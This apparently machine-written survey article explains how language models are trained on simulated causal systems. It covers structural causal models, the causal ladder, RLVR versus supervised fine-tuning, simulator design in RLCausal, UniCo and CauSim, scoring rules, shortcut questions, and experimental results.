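# Training Language Models on Simulated Causal Systems and Testing Whether the Gains Transfer

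## Causal questions and training on checked answers

Training on simulated causal systems is a method for improving how large language models answer questions about cause and effect. Researchers write a small causal system as a computer program, ask a model what would happen if part of the system changed, and run the program to get the correct answer. A computer can generate any number of these programs and questions. It is much less clear whether a model that improves at answering these artificial questions will also do better on medical material, ordinary prose, or tests that other researchers wrote.

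### A causal system in one line of code

The usual formal description of a causal system is the structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, define an SCM as a set of noise variables, the probabilities of their values, a set of variables of interest, and a fixed rule for each variable of interest. Every rule has the form

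v = f(pa, u)

where v is the variable, pa stands for its direct causes (its "parents") and u is its noise variable. A noise variable, also called exogenous, is an input that no other variable in the model causes. It stands for everything the model leaves unexplained. Once the noise variables have their values, nothing random remains.

Take a program with the rule

y = floor(u / x)

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The noise variable u takes each of the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with equal chance. A coin toss, which is the noise variable of x, makes x either 1 or 2.

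Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, called the causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) pairs these levels with seeing, doing and imagining.

An association question concerns what can be inferred about one variable from observing another. Suppose y is observed to be 1 and x is unknown. If x was 1, only u = 1 gives that result, a chance of one in four. If x was 2, both u = 2 and u = 3 give it, a chance of one in two. The coin made both values of x equally likely, so the odds are two to one that x was 2.

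An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and leaves every other rule unchanged. Under do(x = 1), the coin no longer matters and y equals u, so y is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chance. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. After do(y = 1), y carries no information about x because its value was set from outside. The chance that x is 2 therefore stays at one half, whereas observing y = 1 had raised it to two thirds.

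A counterfactual question concerns a case that somebody has already observed. Interventions usually look forward and counterfactuals look back, as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) puts the contrast. Suppose that x was 2 and y came out 1. What would y have been if x had been 1? The calculation has three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer which noise values could have produced the observation. Here u must be 2 or 3, because u = 1 would have given y = 0 and u = 4 would have given y = 2.
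2. **Action:** set x to 1 and leave u alone.
3. **Prediction:** run the program with each remaining noise value. With u = 2, y is 2. With u = 3, y is 3.

So y would have been 2 or 3, with equal probability. The intervention do(x = 1) alone allows four outcomes, and the observation rules out two of them. A model that skips abduction and replies "anything from 1 to 4" has answered the intervention question instead of the counterfactual one.

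The input u must be hidden for the question to test counterfactual reasoning. If the question discloses that u was 3, the answer follows by direct calculation, and the phrase "would have been" adds nothing. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that many earlier tests of counterfactual reasoning had this flaw. Because those tests left nothing hidden to infer, they measured reasoning about interventions instead and overstated models' counterfactual ability.

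The ladder normally ranks questions by the knowledge they demand, because records of what happened cannot in general determine what an intervention would do. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* that when a model receives the complete SCM along with the question, questions at every level can be answered from the same information and differ only in the work they require. Association then usually becomes harder than intervention. In the small program, finding x from y meant weighing two explanations, while do(x = 1) needed only a list of the values of u. A counterfactual requires both kinds of work in sequence.

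### Why real data rarely supply the answers

Training a model on a question requires knowing the right answer. Ordinary records often contain the answers to association questions. Questions about interventions require an experiment, which is slow and expensive where it is possible at all. No experiment can answer a counterfactual question about an individual case. Astorga and colleagues give the example of asking how big a patient's tumour would have been with a drug the patient did not receive. Nobody can return to the same patient on the same day and try the other option. A clinical trial yields averages over groups of patients, which do not determine the answer for one of them.

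A program removes this obstacle because anyone can run it again with the same u and a different x. A verifier, meaning code that decides whether a model's answer is correct, can mark the reply even where several values are right. The answers are exact only for the program itself, and running it cannot show whether its rules resemble anything in a hospital.

Astorga and colleagues name two difficulties besides the shortage of answers. The first is scale. If the drug acts on a blocker, and the blocker affects the tumour through a long chain of steps, a model has to trace every link even when it has all the rules. The second is representation, the form of the description. A mechanism may be easy to follow as code but hard to extract from a long paragraph.

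### Three ways of using the answers

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that some texts become more probable. The methods in this field differ in where those texts come from and how they handle wrong answers.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** takes a question and a finished answer or solution, and trains the model to make that text more probable, fragment by fragment. In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues train on only the final answer, while Vashishtha and colleagues use worked solutions that a stronger model wrote. A result about SFT therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of text the researchers used.

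**Rejection-sampling fine-tuning** trains a model on its own correct solutions. Astorga and colleagues ask the model each training question several times and compare its final answers with those of the simulator (the SCM written as a program). They keep one correct solution per question, by default the first, and run ordinary SFT on the solutions they kept. In their step-by-step curriculum, the updated model then attempts larger programs, and the cycle repeats. For the counterfactual above, a solution that ends in 2 or 3 would pass the check and one that ends in 4 would not. The check covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess with poor reasoning can also pass.

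**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** also begins with sampled attempts, but it gives each one a numerical score, the reward, and adjusts the model so that the average reward rises. Lu and colleagues use

reward = 0.8 × (answer score) + 0.2 × (format score)

The answer score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The format score is between 0 and 1 and depends on whether a program can read the answer and whether the answer is the right length.

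A raw reward is a poor guide by itself, since success on an easy question deserves less weight than success on a hard one. Both teams use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and measures each against the group. In its standard form it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread:

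advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Lu and colleagues sample 32 answers to each question. Suppose that 8 are correct and the other 24 are wrong but properly formatted. The correct answers receive a reward of 1.0 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the text of the correct answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If only one of the 32 answers had been correct, its advantage would have been about +5.6, and the update would have favored its text much more strongly. If all 32 had received the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

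RLVR therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Rejection sampling has the same requirement, because a question with no correct attempts provides no solutions to train on. SFT on solutions from another source does not have this requirement, which is its main practical advantage for a weak model.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *CRoS* that RLVR has become the standard way to train language models to reason, but that rewarding the final answer does not guarantee that the written reasoning helped produce it. RLVR also requires existing answers to check against, as *TRACE* (2026) observes. Mathematics and programming have long had these in answer keys and test suites, and simulators supply them for causal questions.

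### What can change between training and test

A model that scores well after training may have learned a general procedure, or only patterns specific to one question generator. Researchers try to distinguish these by changing something between training and testing. Four changes matter most, and the small program can illustrate each.

| Kind of transfer | What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
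| New instances | The particular programs and values, from the same generator | u runs from 1 to 6, and x was 3 |
| New subject matter | What the variables stand for | u is tablets in stock, x is tablets per pack, y is full packs |
| New causal structure | Which variables affect which, or how many are hidden | A second hidden input w: y = floor((u + w) / x) |
| New representation | The form of the description | A paragraph about a pharmacist filling packs, with no code |

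New structure can make the reasoning longer. If w can be 0 or 1, the observation x = 2 and y = 1 fits four combinations of u and w, whereas before it fit two values of u. New subject matter doesn't change the calculation, but the model could instead rely on information about tablets from its training text.

Experiments do not always separate the four. Astorga and colleagues train on programs whose variables have meaningless four-letter names, then test on unseen programs of the same kind, on medical programs, and on medical systems described in prose. The prose test changes both subject matter and representation, so either change could explain a low score. Vashishtha and colleagues train on programs with if-else branches and test on programs with while-loops, on programs with three hidden inputs, and on arithmetic word problems. Adding a loop arguably changes the code more than the causal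 structure. The programs with three hidden inputs are a better test of new causal structure, although they also contain some loops. Lu and colleagues train on one level of the ladder and test on another, which changes the question but not the kind of system.

### From testing to training, 2023 to 2026

Early tests of causal reasoning, from about 2011, asked about everyday causes in ordinary language. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that a model could pick the right answer from familiar wording, so the tests did not separate causal knowledge from causal reasoning. Two benchmarks from 2023 tried to isolate the reasoning by deriving questions and answers from formal theory.

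*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a dataset built from causal graphs of two to six variables. Each question lists which variables correlate and proposes a causal claim, which counts as valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the correlations. For example, if we know only that A correlates with B, then "A directly causes B" is invalid, since B might cause A. Most of the claims are invalid, so a model that rejected all of them would be right about 85% of the time. The team therefore reported F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a model's "valid" verdicts that are right with the share of valid claims it finds. Random guessing scored 20.38. The best of 17 existing models scored 33.38, and GPT-4, as of April 2023, scored 29.08.

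Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the benchmark's own training questions, and the best one scored 94.74. Its score fell to 55.45 when they reworded the claims without changing the meaning, and to 67.87 when they only renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. Those models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but this pattern is why few people are now persuaded by a high score on questions from the training generator.

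The other benchmark, CLadder, also came from a team under Zhijing Jin in 2023. It has about 10,000 yes-or-no problems across all three levels of the ladder. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that each problem states the causal graph and the relevant probabilities, so CLadder does not test whether a model can recognize when the evidence is too weak for a causal conclusion. The first models tested scored slightly above chance, and CLadder's creators concluded that language models might still be far from reliable causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues found that by 2026 reasoning models regularly scored above 90%. They doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning, because a simple statistical classifier that used only surface features of the questions reached 87%.

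Later tests covered more tasks and relied less on fixed lists of questions. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, assembled 126,334 items and tested 28 models on 46 causal tasks. Earlier evaluations had covered about a tenth of those tasks on average. Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, generated new problems by turning existing ones into code, altering the code, running it to get the new answer, and translating the change back into prose. Models scored lower on the altered problems. *RE-IMAGINE* was designed for evaluation, and its altered problems did not require abduction, but the same method could also produce training data.

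By then, researchers had begun training models on causal examples on a modest scale. In 2024, Alihan Hüyük and colleagues fine-tuned models on factual and counterfactual questions about yes-or-no variables. In October 2025, Vashishtha and colleagues used generated programs both to test models and to train them. In the tests, o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, strong models at the time, lost 25 to 40% in accuracy when a question about the same code changed from intervention to counterfactual. The researchers also used the programs as training data to compare SFT directly with RLVR. Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 on random graphs of ten variables, with 8,000 training questions for each level of the causal ladder.

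Both teams worked from templates or fixed sampling rules. In *CauSim*, Astorga and colleagues instead had language models write the simulators, adding one variable at a time up to ten. The task is still hard for large models without this training. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 44.73% of the questions about programs with meaningless names on the first attempt, where a correct answer must give the right value for every variable in the system.

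## How simulators generate questions and check answers

In a simulator, a generator produces a causal system, a sampler picks a question about it, a solver works out the answer, and a scoring rule compares the model's reply with that answer. Even with an exact solver, the training signal can be poor. The system may rest on an assumption that the question never states, the question may be answerable by a shortcut, or the scoring rule may accept wrong answers. Researchers have built these simulators mainly by sampling graphs at random, filling in code templates that people have checked, or having a language model write programs one variable at a time.

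### Random graphs with exact probabilities

RLCausal, the dataset that Lu and colleagues built, has no subject matter at all. Each system has ten yes-or-no variables with names such as v1 and v2. A program samples the system and the question in three steps:

1. **Graph.** The program starts with a random number of variables that have no causes. It adds the rest one at a time and gives each of them one or two direct causes, picked at random from the variables already there. It then shuffles the names so that the numbering does not reveal the causal order.
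2. **Rules.** For each combination of values that a variable's direct causes can take, the program draws a probability that the variable equals 1. Every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
3. **Question.** The program picks a target variable. An association question adds one observed value, an intervention question adds one forced value, and a counterfactual question adds one of each.

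The solver turns every question into an association question, changing the graph first if necessary. For an intervention, it deletes the arrows into the forced variable and fixes its value. For a counterfactual, it builds a twin network with two copies of every variable except the noise variables, which both copies share. One copy represents what happened and the other what would have happened.

The twin network for the earlier program, y = floor(u / x), contains x and y, their hypothetical counterparts x* and y*, and a single u that feeds both y and y*. Observing x = 2 and y = 1 narrows u to 2 or 3. Setting x* = 1 makes y* equal to u, so it is also 2 or 3. The larger graph combines abduction, action and prediction into one ordinary conditional probability, P(y* | x = 2, y = 1).

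Lu and colleagues calculate such probabilities by variable elimination, a standard algorithm that sums out one variable at a time. In a chain where a causes b and b causes c, the calculation is

P(c) = Σ_b P(c | b) × [ Σ_a P(b | a) × P(a) ]

The inner sum removes a before c enters the calculation, so the solver never has to list all combinations of a, b and c. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and a twin network has many more. The method is exact, but it slows down as graphs grow and variables take more values, so RLCausal uses only yes-or-no variables.

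The exact answer to a counterfactual question also depends on how the noise works, which the probabilities do not determine. For example, suppose that 30% of patients recover without a treatment and 60% recover with it. These probabilities are not enough to determine whether a patient who recovered without the treatment would also have recovered with it.

RLCausal gives each variable an independent noise variable for every combination of its causes' values, and the rule selects the one that applies. The patient's recovery therefore reveals the noise value for "untreated" but nothing about the one for "treated", so the answer is 60%. Another SCM could give each patient a single noise value, spread evenly between 0 and 1, with recovery whenever the value is below 0.3 without treatment or below 0.6 with it. Anyone who recovers untreated then has a value below 0.3 and would certainly recover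 with treatment, so the answer is 100%. The two SCMs imply the same ordinary records and the same result for every experiment, but different answers to this counterfactual question. The solver's answer is exact for the SCM its designers chose.

### Eighteen types of question

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, extended this approach to a wider range of questions. Their generator, UniCo, uses almost the same procedure for sampling graphs but rejects any graph with the same shape as an earlier one. That leaves 4,238 distinct graphs for training and 372 for evaluation, with three to ten variables each. UniCo asks six types of question at each level of the causal ladder:

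| Level | Question type | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Marginal probability | How likely is y? |
| | Conditional probability | How likely is y among cases with x? |
| | Joint probability | How likely are x and y together? |
| | Observed difference | How much more common is y among cases with x than among those without it? |
| | Independence test | Does x carry information about y, perhaps once z is known? |
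| | Markov blanket | Which variables, once known, make all others useless for predicting x? |
| Intervention | Average treatment effect | How much does forcing x change the chance of y? |
| | Conditional treatment effect | How much does it change that chance among cases with z? |
| | Joint treatment effect | What is the effect of forcing two variables together? |
| | Identifiability | Given the graph, can ordinary records determine the effect of x on y? |
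| | Back-door adjustment | Do certain variables block all routes from x to y that start with an arrow into x? |
| | Front-door adjustment | Can a variable between x and y reveal the effect despite a hidden common cause? |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual probability | Given what happened, how likely would y have been under a different x? |
| | Effect on the treated | How much did x change the chance of y in cases that actually had x? |
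| | Natural direct effect | How much would x change y if a variable between them stayed at its level without x? |
| | Natural indirect effect | How much would y change if only that intermediate variable shifted as x would shift it? |
| | Probability of necessity | x and y both happened. Would y have failed to happen without x? |
| | Probability of sufficiency | Neither happened. Would x have brought about y? |

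Five of the types concern only the arrows in the graph: independence, Markov blanket, identifiability and the two kinds of adjustment. The other thirteen require a number, and UniCo presents them in symbols, as Python code and in prose. For the prose version, one call to a language model matches the variables to people and events in a news report, an encyclopedia paragraph or a story summary. A second call rewrites the question as a narrative, such as one about a dispute between a bishop and the government of Argentina. The full training set has 66,603 examples, with 27,220 in symbols, 19,720 in code and 19,663 in prose.

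The generator makes surface patterns less useful in several ways. It varies the wording and the number of decimal places. It removes probabilities that the question does not require in only about half of the systems, so a model cannot assume that every number matters. It also rejects questions whose answer is zero because no chain of arrows leads from the treatment to the outcome.

Dai and colleagues checked 50 random questions by hand from each of UniCo, CLadder and CaLM, the dataset in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*. They found no faults in UniCo, four ambiguous questions in CaLM and eight faulty questions in CLadder: two lacked necessary information, five were ambiguous and one had the wrong answer. The question with the wrong answer gives a 52% chance of a condition, a 58% chance of the outcome with the condition and a 23% chance without it. The overall chance of the outcome is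 therefore 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.412, but the answer key lists the outcome as more likely than not.

The team audited its own data and checked only 50 questions. Finding no faults in a sample that size is compatible with a true fault rate of up to about 6%. The team's worked example also omits an assumption in two of its three representations. The Python version specifies independent noise of the kind RLCausal uses, but the symbolic and prose versions give only the graph and the probabilities. The answer to the example's counterfactual question is about 0.19 with independent noise, but the same graph and probabilities give about 0.12 with a single noise value for each variable. A model that assumed a single noise value when given the symbolic or prose version would be marked wrong without having contradicted anything in the question.

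### Code templates with a hidden input

Writing the system as code avoids this gap, because the program specifies how the hidden input enters the calculation. Vashishtha and colleagues generate short Python functions from templates. Claude-4-Sonnet drafted the templates and the code blocks that fill them, and the researchers checked both by hand. They used eight templates for training and three or four for each test.

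Each template has three kinds of slot. Some hold parts that every function needs, such as the line that draws the hidden input r at random. Others take whole blocks of code, such as the condition of an if-statement or the contents of a branch. The smallest slots take single operators and numbers. Changing a block changes the function's logic, so one template can produce programs that differ in more than their numbers. The team then removes duplicates.

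Every question reports one run of the function and asks what the output would have been for a different x with the same r. The training functions end with a remainder operation, written "mod", so that several values of r can fit the same observation. Consider the rule

y = (x × r) mod 6

where r is a hidden whole number from 2 to 8 and the observed run had x = 2 and y = 4. The values 2, 5 and 8 all fit. If x had been 1, they would have given 2, 5 and 2, so the valid answers are 2 and 5. A model that stops at the first r that fits finds only one of them.

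Revealing r turns each counterfactual question into an intervention question about the same code. A difference in accuracy between the two versions therefore mostly reflects the extra work of inferring r (abduction), though the counterfactual version can also require a longer list of answers.

The same method produces arithmetic word problems. Each starts as a small graph of quantities, such as the number of trays for an office party and the price per tray. The story omits one quantity, such as a service fee. A program varies the omitted quantity and regenerates the problem if the final answer does not change.

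Human checking makes obvious nonsense less likely, but it limits variety to what a few templates can express. The generator can produce any number of functions without producing a new kind of structure.

### Programs that grow one variable at a time

A random sampler needs someone to decide in advance which graphs, rules and noise distributions it may draw. A language model can instead write rules from what it has already learned, including rules about medicine. Astorga and colleagues give this as a reason for having language models write the programs in CauSim, and they separately compare the training value of the two kinds of program. Long programs are hard to write correctly in one attempt, so CauSim builds them in four stages:

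1. **Specification.** The language model writes a small starting program, with a stated subject and a stated shape for the graph.
2. **Planning.** The model receives a summary of the program without the full code. It proposes one new variable and its noise variable, and names the variables that will affect it and those it will affect.
3. **Execution.** The model writes the new rule. It sees the full code only for the variables that the new one will affect, because their rules have to change. For the direct causes of the new variable it sees short descriptions.
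4. **Verification.** Ordinary code, with no language model involved, checks the result. If a check fails, the model tries again up to a set limit.

The last three stages repeat until the program is large enough. Suppose the program contains y = floor(u / x) and the plan adds a variable z that affects y. The model then writes a rule for z and changes the rule for y, perhaps to floor((u + z) / x). The model does not see the rule for x, so it cannot break that rule by accident.

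The checks cover the form of the program:

- It uses only permitted libraries and does not open files or contact other computers.
- Its arrows contain no cycle, and every variable connects to the rest.
- Each variable of interest has its own noise variable, and no noise variable feeds two of them.
- The number of variables and the shape of the graph match the request. The main experiments use chains, graphs where many causes meet in one effect, and graphs arranged in layers.
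- The program runs without an error.

None of these checks tests whether a rule is sensible, so a medical program in which vaccination causes infection would pass. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that verification does not show that programs are realistic or varied, and that a weak generator could produce valid programs that are shallow and repetitive.

To test whether building programs in steps helps, the team first asked two models to write a connected program of 20 variables in one attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 50 of 100 tries and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in 5. GPT-5 wrote the wrong number of variables in 44 tries, while Qwen left some variables unconnected in 75. As the programs got larger, both models' success rates fell more slowly when they built the programs in steps than when they wrote them in one attempt.

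The comparison does not control for compute. Building 20 variables step by step takes at least 39 model calls, one for the starting program and two for each of the 19 additions. Qwen also had up to three attempts at each call. GPT-5 had only one attempt per call, so repeated attempts cannot explain its improvement.

Once a program has passed, CauSim generates questions by running it. It first estimates which values each variable can take, by default from 2,000 random runs. For each question, it then lists the combinations of hidden noise values, and drops the question if there are too many to list in full. Otherwise, it keeps the combinations that reproduce the observation and runs the changed program with each of them to get the possible outcomes.

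"Complete" here means covering all the values that turned up in the random runs. A noise value with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in each run has about a 14% chance of never appearing in 2,000 runs. If a value never appears, CauSim could mark a possible answer as wrong, or treat a question with two possible answers as having one. The programs printed in the paper mostly choose among a few fairly common values, so such errors are probably rare.

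### Turning documents into programs and programs into prose

Astorga and colleagues also use the step-by-step method for formalization, which turns an existing description into an executable SCM. Their main example is the NIH Stroke Scale, a scoring sheet clinicians use to rate the severity of a stroke. Under one of its rules, a patient whose consciousness score is 3 automatically scores 2 for loss of sensation. In code, the sensation score becomes a variable with the consciousness score as a direct cause.

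Qwen2.5-7B formalized the sheet successfully in 52 of 100 tries when it worked step by step, compared with 20 of 100 when it wrote the whole program at once. Working step by step also raised success on two small networks of variables with complete probability tables, from 69 to 84 tries out of 100 on Asia and from 51 to 74 on Cancer.

An attempt counted as successful if the program passed all the checks and had the same causal structure as a reference program, which GPT-5 had written and the researchers had checked by hand. This tests the causal arrows between variables more than the rules, so a program with the right arrows could still give the wrong score for some combination of symptoms. The test also needs a correct reference, which nobody has for a new document. Without one, the remaining checks would not detect a missing arrow if the variable was still connected in some other way.

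The stroke program also uses probabilities that did not come from the stroke scale. The instructions require the model to make every score on an item equally likely, which real patients' scores are not. The program can therefore show correctly which total scores the sheet allows after a change, but its probabilities can't be used to estimate how likely those totals are in real patients.

Informalization turns a program into prose, so that the program's exact answers can serve as labels for the prose. CauSim instructs the language model to keep every name, describe each rule completely and add nothing. It then checks the prose by turning it back into a program and testing whether the new program has the same meaning and behavior as the original.

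Astorga and colleagues call this round trip a proxy for checking that the meaning has survived, but unclear prose can pass it. Suppose the description of the small program reads, "y is u divided by x, as a whole number." A language model would probably translate that back as floor(u / x), because programmers usually do whole-number division that way, and the check would pass. A reader could just as reasonably round to the nearest whole number. With u = 3 and x = 2, the program gives 1 and the reader gets 2, which would be marked wrong.

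The check can also reject a clear description if the model makes a mistake while translating it back. This only wastes a usable description, whereas an unclear description that passes enters the training data with a label that looks exact.

### Three scoring rules for one question

The three teams also differ in what they count as a correct answer. An example is the counterfactual from the small program, where y would have been 2 or 3 depending on u.

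Astorga and colleagues accept any outcome that could have occurred, so a model may answer either 2 or 3. Vashishtha and colleagues ask for the complete list of possible outcomes, and report both exact matches and F1, which gives partial credit. A model that answers only "2" names one of the two valid outcomes and no invalid ones, so it gets an F1 of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Lu and colleagues ask for probabilities. They round the model's answer and the correct answer to two decimal places and measure the total variation distance between them:

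distance = ½ × Σ | model's probability − correct probability |

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. During training, the distance must be below 0.01 for the answer to earn its reward. In evaluation, a distance of exactly 0.01 also passes. For a yes-or-no variable, then, the training rule demands the correct probability to two decimal places, while the evaluation rule allows an error of 0.01.

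Now suppose u = 2 is nine times as likely as u = 3. The observation fits both values, so y would have been 2 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1.

| Scoring rule | Correct answer when u = 2 and u = 3 are equally likely | Correct answer when u = 2 is nine times as likely | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any possible outcome (Astorga and colleagues) | 2, or 3 | 2, or 3 | An answer of 3 earns full marks despite its 10% chance |
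| All possible outcomes (Vashishtha and colleagues) | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | A model that thinks both equally likely earns full marks |
| Probabilities within 0.01 (Lu and colleagues) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | Near misses earn no more than wild errors |

Only the last rule detects the change in the odds. An answer of 0.5 and 0.5 is now at a distance of 0.4 and fails. But an answer of 0.88 and 0.12 also fails, even though it may come from sound causal reasoning followed by a small arithmetic error. It gets the same answer score as 0.1 and 0.9, which reverses the odds. A low score under this rule may therefore reflect poor calculation as well as poor causal reasoning.

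Accepting any possible outcome also makes it easier to guess correctly. A model that skips abduction and picks at random from 1 to 4 would be right half the time. CauSim reduces this risk by asking for every variable of interest at once, so a lucky guess about one is not enough. The main experiments also use only questions with a single valid outcome, for which accepting any possible outcome is the same as requiring an exact match. Ignoring probability therefore has little effect on CauSim's main results, but it would matter much more for a model that had to advise on risks, where the right advice often depends on whether an outcome has a 90% or a 10% chance.

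### Correct answers that need no causal reasoning

Even with an exact answer and a strict scoring rule, a model may not learn the intended skill, because it may be able to reach the answer by easier means. Dai and colleagues found that 57.9% of the intervention and counterfactual questions they sampled without a filter could be answered with a calculation from a lower level of the ladder. They call such questions "causally naive". A typical one asks for the effect of forcing x, but comparing the cases that happened to have x with those that did not gives the same number, so a model that cannot tell an intervention from an observation would still answer correctly.

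For treatment effects, the team finds such questions with a test called d-separation. It considers every path between two variables, regardless of which way the arrows point, and asks whether something blocks each one. Either of two conditions blocks a path:

- The path runs through a known variable m where two arrowheads do not meet, as in a → m → b or a ← m → b.
- The path runs through a variable m where two arrowheads do meet, as in a → m ← b, and neither m nor anything downstream of it is known.

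If every path is blocked, the two variables are d-separated, and neither carries any further information about the other.

The test for a naive question deletes all arrows that leave the treatment x and checks whether x and the outcome y are now d-separated, given the evidence z. If so, a standard theorem (the second rule of Pearl's do-calculus) allows the intervention to be replaced by an observation:

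P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z)

Deleting the arrows out of x removes its effect. Any connection that remains between x and the outcome comes from somewhere else, usually a common cause. If no connection remains, the whole difference in outcome between cases with and without x is due to x, so observing x gives the same answer as forcing it.

One of the team's examples has five variables. X3 causes X4 and X0, and X4 causes X0, X1 and X2. The question asks for the effect of X4 on X2. Once the arrows out of X4 are deleted, nothing connects X4 to X2, so the question is naive. A question about the effect of X4 on X0 would not be naive, because X3 influences both variables and the path X4 ← X3 → X0 would remain open. A plain comparison would mix the effect of X4 with that of X3, and a model would have to separate the two.

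Counterfactual questions need different tests. UniCo counts a question about a counterfactual probability as naive if the changed variable does not affect any of the evidence. The evidence would then be the same in the hypothetical case, so a model can combine it with the intervention without using a twin network. The question about floor(u / x) is not naive because y is downstream of x.

UniCo's sampler rejects many of the naive questions, which lowers their share to 37.9%. The team had aimed for less than 30% in every question type and missed that target for several of them:

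| Question type | Naive before filtering | Naive after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 73.5% | 39.2% |
| Conditional treatment effect | 82.3% | 36.0% |
| Counterfactual probability | 35.6% | 26.6% |
| Effect on the treated | 73.5% | 36.8% |
| Natural indirect effect | 95.5% | 90.1% |
| Natural direct effect | 95.5% | 88.8% |
| Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency | 0% | 0% |

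Almost half of the remaining naive questions are about the two natural effects. Such questions count as naive unless the intermediate variable and the outcome share a cause other than the treatment, and small random graphs seldom contain the extra variables and arrows this requires.

Naive questions are also easier in practice. Before any training on UniCo, Qwen3-8B answered 29.3% of them correctly, compared with 17.1% of the others. The gap was wider for some question types, such as the effect on the treated, where it answered 46.5% of naive questions correctly and 6.0% of the others. Filtering also helped training slightly. Training on a dataset of the same size with the natural share of naive questions gave 1.7% lower accuracy on UniCo's test than training on the filtered one.

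The true share of questions with shortcuts may be higher than 37.9%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for some types, such as counterfactual probability, a question that passes the test must have a shortcut, but one that fails may have one too. The tests also cover only shortcuts that replace one level of the ladder with another.

Rounding creates a different shortcut in RLCausal. In many questions, a model could ignore the observation or intervention and still be right, because it changes the target's probability too little to show at two decimal places. Lu and colleagues exclude these questions from their main analysis.

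CauSim's use of questions with a single valid outcome gives models another possible shortcut. A counterfactual can have only one outcome because the observation reveals the relevant noise, in which case abduction is necessary. It can also have only one because the remaining uncertainty makes no difference after the intervention, and then a model can skip abduction. Astorga and colleagues print a counterfactual prompt that is an extreme example of the second kind. The program has one variable of interest, which was observed to be true. The intervention sets it to false and the question asks for its value, so a model can answer "false" without reasoning about the noise. The training programs have at least two variables, which rules out this exact case but not milder versions of it.

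Exact answers keep wrong solutions out of the training data only if researchers use them to filter it. To produce worked solutions for SFT, Dai and colleagues have three larger open models try each question twice, then pick one of the correct solutions at random. If all six attempts fail, they keep a wrong one. Some of UniCo's training texts, most likely those for the hardest questions, therefore end in a wrong answer even though the solver had computed the right one.

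## Experiments comparing imitation with reward

Four studies have trained language models on simulated causal problems both by imitation (SFT) and by reward (RLVR). The reward-trained models usually scored higher, and their lead often grew when the test differed from the training questions. But the SFT models imitated very different things, from only a pair of probabilities to a stronger model's complete investigation.

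### Bare answers against rewarded reasoning

Lu and colleagues trained open Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 32B). Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each model trained on 8,000 questions from one level of the causal ladder, covering 80 systems of ten yes-or-no variables. It then answered questions from all three levels about 200 new systems. The SFT models learned to state the final probabilities immediately. The RLVR models wrote out their reasoning first, and their reward depended on the final probabilities.

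The main results leave out questions where the observation or intervention makes no visible difference to the answer. This leaves 2,098 of the 8,000 intervention questions, 3,940 association questions and only 712 counterfactual questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models trained and tested on the same level. "None" means the original model, prompted to reason.

| Size | Training | Intervention | Association | Counterfactual |
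|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 16.5 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| | SFT | 56.4 | 36.0 | 10.7 |
| | RLVR | 50.0 | 26.3 | 7.0 |
| 7B | None | 51.0 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| | SFT | 58.2 | 40.4 | 15.3 |
| | RLVR | 90.4 | 57.4 | 13.6 |
| 32B | None | 89.4 | 58.7 | 11.0 |
| | SFT | 69.8 | 48.0 | 18.1 |
| | RLVR | 97.4 | 78.0 | 16.4 |

At 7B and 32B, RLVR beat SFT by 17 to 32 points on intervention and association questions, but at 3B, SFT won on every level. Without training, the 32B model scored 89.4% on interventions when it reasoned, about 20 points more than it did after SFT, when it answered immediately. SFT did improve its immediate answers, which had started at 55.4%, but this was the wrong skill to train in a model that could already work through the problem.

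The gap between RLVR and SFT depends on how many variables matter to the question. On intervention questions with one or two relevant variables, both 7B models scored above 99%. With three or four, RLVR scored 91.6% and SFT 13.1%. With five to ten, RLVR scored 58.6% and SFT 16.4%. The SFT model had learned to answer questions that need almost no calculation. Its other answers were often roughly right. The gap narrows when the scoring rule allows larger errors, so the strict rule accounts for part of RLVR's lead.

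The results in the counterfactual column are only weak evidence that SFT works better than RLVR. SFT leads by 12 questions out of 712 at both 7B and 32B, which could easily be chance. Neither method taught the models much about counterfactuals. RLVR models trained on association questions did slightly better on counterfactuals than those trained on counterfactuals (18.1% to 16.4% at 32B). Describing the twin-network method in the prompt did not help either.

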